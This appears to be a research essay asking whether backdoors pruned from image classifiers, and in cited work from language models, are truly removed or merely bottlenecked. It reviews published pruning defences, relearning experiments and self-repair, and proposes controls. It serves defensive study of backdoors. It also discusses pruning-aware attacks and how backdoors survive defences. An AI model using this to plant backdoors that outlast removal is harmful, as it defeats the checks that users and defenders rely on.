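
1. Pruning a few channels brings the attack success rate (ASR) close to zero and leaves clean accuracy almost unchanged.
2. Brief retraining on a few poisoned images brings ASR back up, but the same retraining does not give a clean network the backdoor.
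3. The pruned network has therefore kept something that helps with the backdoor and that a clean network lacks.
4. Whatever it kept lies outside the pruned channels.
5. Before pruning, this remainder worked through the pruned channels, either by supplying their input or by acting on their output.

If all of this is true, the pruned channels were a bottleneck in a wider computation. Researchers have measured the attack success rate falling and then returning. The rest is inference, and at least four other explanations could account for the same measurements.

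### Four other explanations

**Retraining may have reopened the pruned channels.** If pruning only set a scale to zero, the old filter is still there, and whatever the network kept of the backdoor could lie entirely inside the pruned channels. In the ANP-pruned networks of Min and colleagues, retuning raised clean accuracy from 93.22% to 93.99% for SSBA and from 93.40% to 94.26% for LC, while the clean network lost a little accuracy under the same retuning. This is a small clue that the pruned networks had accuracy to regain, so the clean images may also have pushed some scales away from zero. For BadNets, clean accuracy stayed at about 93.75% while ASR rose to 100%, so a general recovery doesn't explain that backdoor's return, though reopened channels still could.

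**The selection missed some backdoor channels.** Suppose twelve channels in one layer carry the trigger's signal and a defender prunes nine. The remaining three may be too weak to make the network classify a frog as a plane, but retraining only has to strengthen them to restore the backdoor. In that case, the three channels had carried the signal in parallel with the pruned nine, so the pruned channels were not a bottleneck.

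Any network trained on photographs has edge and corner detectors, but in the clean-model control these general features were not enough for a clean network to learn the checkerboard trigger from five poisoned images. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) examines "natural backdoors", triggers that work on models nobody has poisoned. After Fine-Pruning, which reduced accuracy by less than 2%, one type of natural backdoor worked as well as before and another only slightly less well. But a search had fitted those triggers to the networks, whereas an attacker chooses a checkerboard in advance.

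Pruning may have made the network easier to retrain, because a network that has just lost channels may make larger errors, which produce larger gradients. The clean network in the control had lost no channels. Backdoors returned just as quickly in fine-tuned networks, so this effect is unlikely to be the main cause, but it could have contributed to the results for ANP.

### What each explanation predicts

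Five further tests could help separate these explanations. Each ends with the same brief retraining on a few poisoned images. In the table, "returns" means ASR rises about as far as it did in the original retuning test, and "stays low" means it ends near the unpruned clean network's level of a few per cent.

| Explanation | Pruned channels locked at zero | Pruned channels' filters reset first | Only later layers retrained | Random channels pruned from a clean network | Clean network pruned by the same method |
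|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | Returns | Returns | Stays low | Stays low | Stays low |
| Pruned channels reopened | Stays low | Stays low | Stays low | Stays low | Stays low |
| Selection missed channels | Returns | Returns | Returns | Stays low | Stays low |
| General features are enough | Returns | Returns | Returns | Returns | Returns |
| Pruning eases retraining | Returns | Returns | Probably returns | Returns | Returns |

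Locking the pruned channels at zero prevents further training from reopening them. If the channels were a bottleneck, the earlier detectors still respond to the trigger, and other channels can learn to pass on the detectors' signal. If the pruned channels were the whole backdoor, training has to build it again from general features, as it would in a clean network.

Resetting the filters gives the pruned channels new random incoming weights but lets them train. The predictions are the same, but the results would be harder to interpret because a reset doesn't change the outgoing weights. In the toy network where one channel was the whole backdoor, its outgoing weight of 6 would still multiply the error signal that reaches the new filter. The channel might therefore relearn the checkerboard faster than a clean network would.

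Retraining only the later layers tests whether the pruned channels were a bottleneck or the selection missed some channels. The researcher freezes every layer up to and including the pruned one, so the later layers can use only the trigger signal that still passes through it. Suppose the selection missed one channel, which outputs 1 on a triggered frog image and adds 6 points to the "plane" score. "Frog" still leads by 4 points, so the attack success rate is zero. At a learning rate of 0.1, training the weight from that channel to "plane" closes the gap in about 50 steps. If the pruned channels were the only route, no trigger signal reaches the later layers for retraining to strengthen.

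This prediction holds only if the pruning is confined to one layer and no skip connection bypasses that layer. ANP prunes throughout a ResNet-18, so neither condition holds there. The small MNIST network of Wu and Wang would be a better place to start. Pruning two channels in its second convolutional layer stopped the backdoor, and only a fully connected layer and the output layer follow. One could freeze both convolutional layers and retrain the rest, then repeat the experiment while also training the convolutional layers, except for the two pruned channels. If the backdoor returned only in the second run, that would be good evidence for a bottleneck.

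Pruning random channels from the backdoored network would be a useful check on the original fall in ASR, but probably a poor test of relearning, because the backdoor might still work and leave nothing to relearn. The table therefore uses a clean network. If random pruning made that network learn the backdoor from five images, losing channels would itself be helping it learn. Pruning a clean network with ANP tests whether the particular channels ANP chooses also matter.

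The last two explanations have the same row of predictions, but their predictions differ for a clean, unpruned network. If general features were enough, that network should have learned the backdoor too, but it did not. This leaves four explanations, which a researcher could separate by locking the pruned channels, retraining only the later layers, and pruning a clean network with the same method.

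More than one explanation may be partly right. For example, if ASR returned to 100% when the pruned channels were trainable but to 60% when they were locked, reopening would explain only part of the return.

### How close published experiments come

**Locked channels.** I know of no published version of this test on a backdoored convolutional classifier. The closest experiment on such networks is the pruning-aware attack of Liu and colleagues, in which the attacker trains a clean network, deletes its dormant channels and trains the smaller network on poisoned data. The attacker then restores the deleted channels, lowering their biases to keep them dormant. The deleted channels are therefore absent while the network learns the backdoor.

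The smaller networks learned the backdoor about as well as full-sized ones did under the ordinary attack, except on traffic signs, where ASR was about 9 points lower. A convolutional network can therefore learn a backdoor without those channels, and losing them did not obviously help it learn. But the attacker used far more poisoned data than a retuning test does, adding 300 triggered recordings to 3,000 clean ones for speech and a poisoned copy of every training image for traffic signs. That much data could easily hide a difference in learning speed.

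Fu and Gao's relearning test on a language model kept the pruned parts from returning, so its result counts against reopening as a general explanation. But their pruning was too incomplete to rule out missed channels.

Some defences reset weights and then retrain on clean images. Lin and colleagues set only part of each suspect filter to zero, and clean fine-tuning afterwards raised ASR by a few points. *Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples* (2024) proposes a fuller reset. It draws new random weights for suspected neurons in the classifier layer, then retrains the network with an added term that pushes those neurons' weights away from their old direction. That term is useful in a defence, but it makes the method unsuitable for testing whether the backdoor returns, because it discourages that return. The reset also leaves any detectors in earlier layers in place.

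*PBP* (2024) reports that backdoored malware classifiers often converge back to the backdoored function even when fine-tuned only on clean data, and it proposes perturbing the backdoor-related neurons before fine-tuning. This is a reason to take the return of old weights seriously, but it does not show whether a few poisoned images could rebuild the backdoor around neurons that had been reset.

Min and colleagues do not report a retuning run with part of the network frozen, such as one that retunes only the later layers, so their results can't distinguish a bottleneck from missed channels.

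Fu and Gao ran a random-removal control on language models. Removing the direction in which the trigger changes each matrix's output brought ASR to 0%, while removing random directions left it at 72.9%. This comparison is not decisive because the two edits differed greatly in size. The targeted edit changed the adapter's weights by 21.94%. Removing a random direction changes almost nothing, because a random direction in 896 dimensions has an expected overlap of only about 0.89% with the eight-dimensional space that the adapter can write to.

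Another of their comparisons suggests that the size of an edit matters. They removed a single shared direction from all matrices with the same output dimension. This direction was mostly unrelated to the right one for each matrix, and removing it left at least 98.1% of the trigger's effect on the adapter's output. ASR still fell from 60.4% to 24.2%, and to 9.6% when they matched the size of the edit. A large enough edit can evidently block much of a backdoor's effect even if it removes the wrong direction. A fair random control for convolutional networks should therefore match how much the pruning removes as well as the number of channels. Otherwise the random set may consist largely of channels that hardly do anything.

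Min and colleagues do not describe a control in which a clean network is pruned and then retrained. The experiment on natural backdoors did prune clean classifiers, but it searched for triggers instead of retraining the models. The pruned models were no easier to fool, which is mild evidence that Fine-Pruning does not make a network generally more susceptible to triggers. The experiment did not measure how fast the pruned models would learn a new trigger.

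### Language models that relearn a removed concept

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, studied relearning in models without backdoors. They fine-tuned three small language models to find and label names in text. They then ranked all the neurons by how differently they respond to location names and to other words, set the weights of the top half to zero, and retrained the models on the same task. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, combines the share of names that the model finds with the share of its labels that are correct. These are the averages over three runs for two of the models:

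| Model and pruned neurons | Before pruning | After pruning | After 2 epochs | After 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, location neurons | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, location neurons | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| DistilGPT2, random neurons | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

Lo and colleagues conclude that models quickly regain a removed concept by moving it to other neurons. DistilBERT's recovery is large, but the two epochs of retraining were not many fewer than the three used for the original fine-tuning. The experiment also lacks a counterpart to the clean-model control, such as a pruned model that had never learned to label names. It therefore shows that the remaining neurons can do the task, but not that the model relearned it faster because of its earlier training.

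In DistilGPT2, pruning random neurons as a control did much more damage than pruning the location neurons, so the ranking had not picked out the neurons most important to this model. The randomly pruned model took longer to return to its original score, which Lo and colleagues describe as slower recovery, but it started much lower and gained more in the first two epochs (0.111, compared with 0.069 for the model without its location neurons). The model without its location neurons ended well above its original score, which suggests that the extra training helped regardless of the pruning.

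The evidence that the concept moved to earlier layers is also weaker than it looks. In DistilBERT, the last layer's share of location-sensitive neurons fell from 22% to 9%, while layer 4's share rose from 14% to 20%. But the measure ranks neurons against one another and counts the upper half as sensitive. If the most sensitive neurons disappear, others move into the upper half even if they have not become more sensitive.

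The figures for DistilGPT2 are also inconsistent. The last layer of the unpruned model holds 25.8% of the sensitive neurons in one table but 7.0% in the table for random pruning. The two columns in the random-pruning table may have been swapped. If so, random pruning produced much the same shift towards earlier layers as pruning the location neurons did.

The idea that some remaining units are "primed" to take over could apply to convolutional networks. One DistilBERT neuron responded strongly to "Egyptian" and "Bronze" before pruning, and to "Palestinian" and "Maltese" after retraining. Similarly, a channel that already responds weakly to a corner patch might become a checkerboard detector more easily than one that does not. Lo and colleagues warn that the relation between a neuron's old and new concepts is unclear, because most neurons scored as similar before and after retraining.

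The speed of recovery does not generalize to the retuning test. Lo and colleagues removed half of all the neurons and retrained on almost 15,000 sentences, while the retuning test on CIFAR-10 removed selected channels and used at most ten poisoned images. Location names are also common in ordinary text, so the models had probably learned a good deal about them before fine-tuning, unlike a checkerboard in the corner of an image. Lo and colleagues' method section also does not state whether the zeroed weights stayed at zero during retraining, so reopening could explain the recovery there too.

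### Self-repair without retraining

A network can sometimes compensate for a missing part immediately. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter language model completing factual statements, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured how the logit of the model's original answer changed.

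They distinguish two ways of measuring a component's importance. Write $Y$ for the logit, $Z$ for the component's output, $z'$ for its replacement, and $M=m$ for holding everything else at its original value:

$$\mathrm{total}=Y(Z=z')-Y,\qquad \mathrm{direct}=Y(Z=z',\,M=m)-Y$$

Unlike the direct effect, the total effect of an ablation includes the reactions of later layers. Over 1,209 prompts, the total effect was often smaller than the direct one. A later attention layer would contribute more to the original answer, and late fully connected layers that normally lower that answer's logit would lower it less. In the middle of the network, these reactions restored about 70% of the lost logit without any change to the model's weights.

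Self-repair cannot by itself explain why a backdoor returns after retraining, because it happens as soon as the component is removed, so the ASR measured after pruning already includes its effect. But ASR can be low even after a lot of self-repair. In the toy network where the gate adds 12 points to "plane", "frog" leads by 10 without the gate. If other channels restore 70% of the 12 points, or 8.4, after a defender prunes the gate, "frog" still leads by 1.6 and ASR is zero. Retraining through the ten surviving detectors would then need only two or three steps instead of 11.

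A researcher could look for self-repair in a pruned classifier by comparing the "plane" logit on triggered and clean versions of the same images. If the trigger still raised the logit, either other channels had compensated for the pruned ones or the selection had missed some of the backdoor's channels. Comparing the total and direct effects of the pruning would help to distinguish these cases, because a missed channel contributes both before and after pruning, while self-repair appears only afterwards.

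McGrath and colleagues note that their definitions apply to any deterministic feedforward network, including convolutional classifiers. The mechanism they describe does not carry over to a standard ResNet, which has no attention layers, but skip connections may provide something similar. McGrath and colleagues cite earlier work which found that residual image classifiers behave like collections of shallower networks and that their layers often do not depend on one another. A ResNet could therefore have several partial routes for a trigger. The 70% figure is specific to factual recall in one language model, so there is no reason to expect the same amount of repair in a backdoored ResNet.

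### What a successful cut does establish

The original pruning results are causal findings even if the bottleneck reading is right. Changing a few channels and leaving the other weights alone stops the trigger from working, while the network still recognises frogs and ships. In the terms of McGrath and colleagues, the fall in ASR reflects the total effect of removing those channels. The backdoor would still have needed them even if fifty other channels helped to detect the checkerboard.

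Liu and colleagues' pruning curves illustrate this, although Fine-Pruning removes many channels. After the dormant channels were gone, ASR fell sharply while clean accuracy held, and clean accuracy fell only later. On traffic signs, ASR had fallen from 98% to 35% when clean accuracy was down about 4 points. Pruning dormant channels doesn't replace a matched random control, but the sharp fall does identify channels that the backdoor needed and the clean task could largely do without.

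This is enough for some defenders. A surviving checkerboard detector does no harm if it cannot affect the output and nobody retrains the network. What remains after pruning matters more to someone who plans to train the model further or wants to know how the network computes the backdoor.

The fall in ASR shows that the backdoor needed the channels, but not that they carried everything it needed. One could test that without any retraining, by running a clean frog through the original backdoored network and setting the suspected channels to the values they take when the frog has the checkerboard. In the notation used for the two readings, the score for "plane" would be

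$$r(x)+g\big(h(\delta(x))\big)$$

If the network classified most such frog images as planes, the suspected channels would be enough to set off the rest of the backdoor. If it rarely did, the trigger must also act through channels that the selection missed. The test would not show whether the suspected channels are a bottleneck or the whole computation, because either would produce the answer "plane". Telling the two apart would still require locking the channels at zero and retraining.
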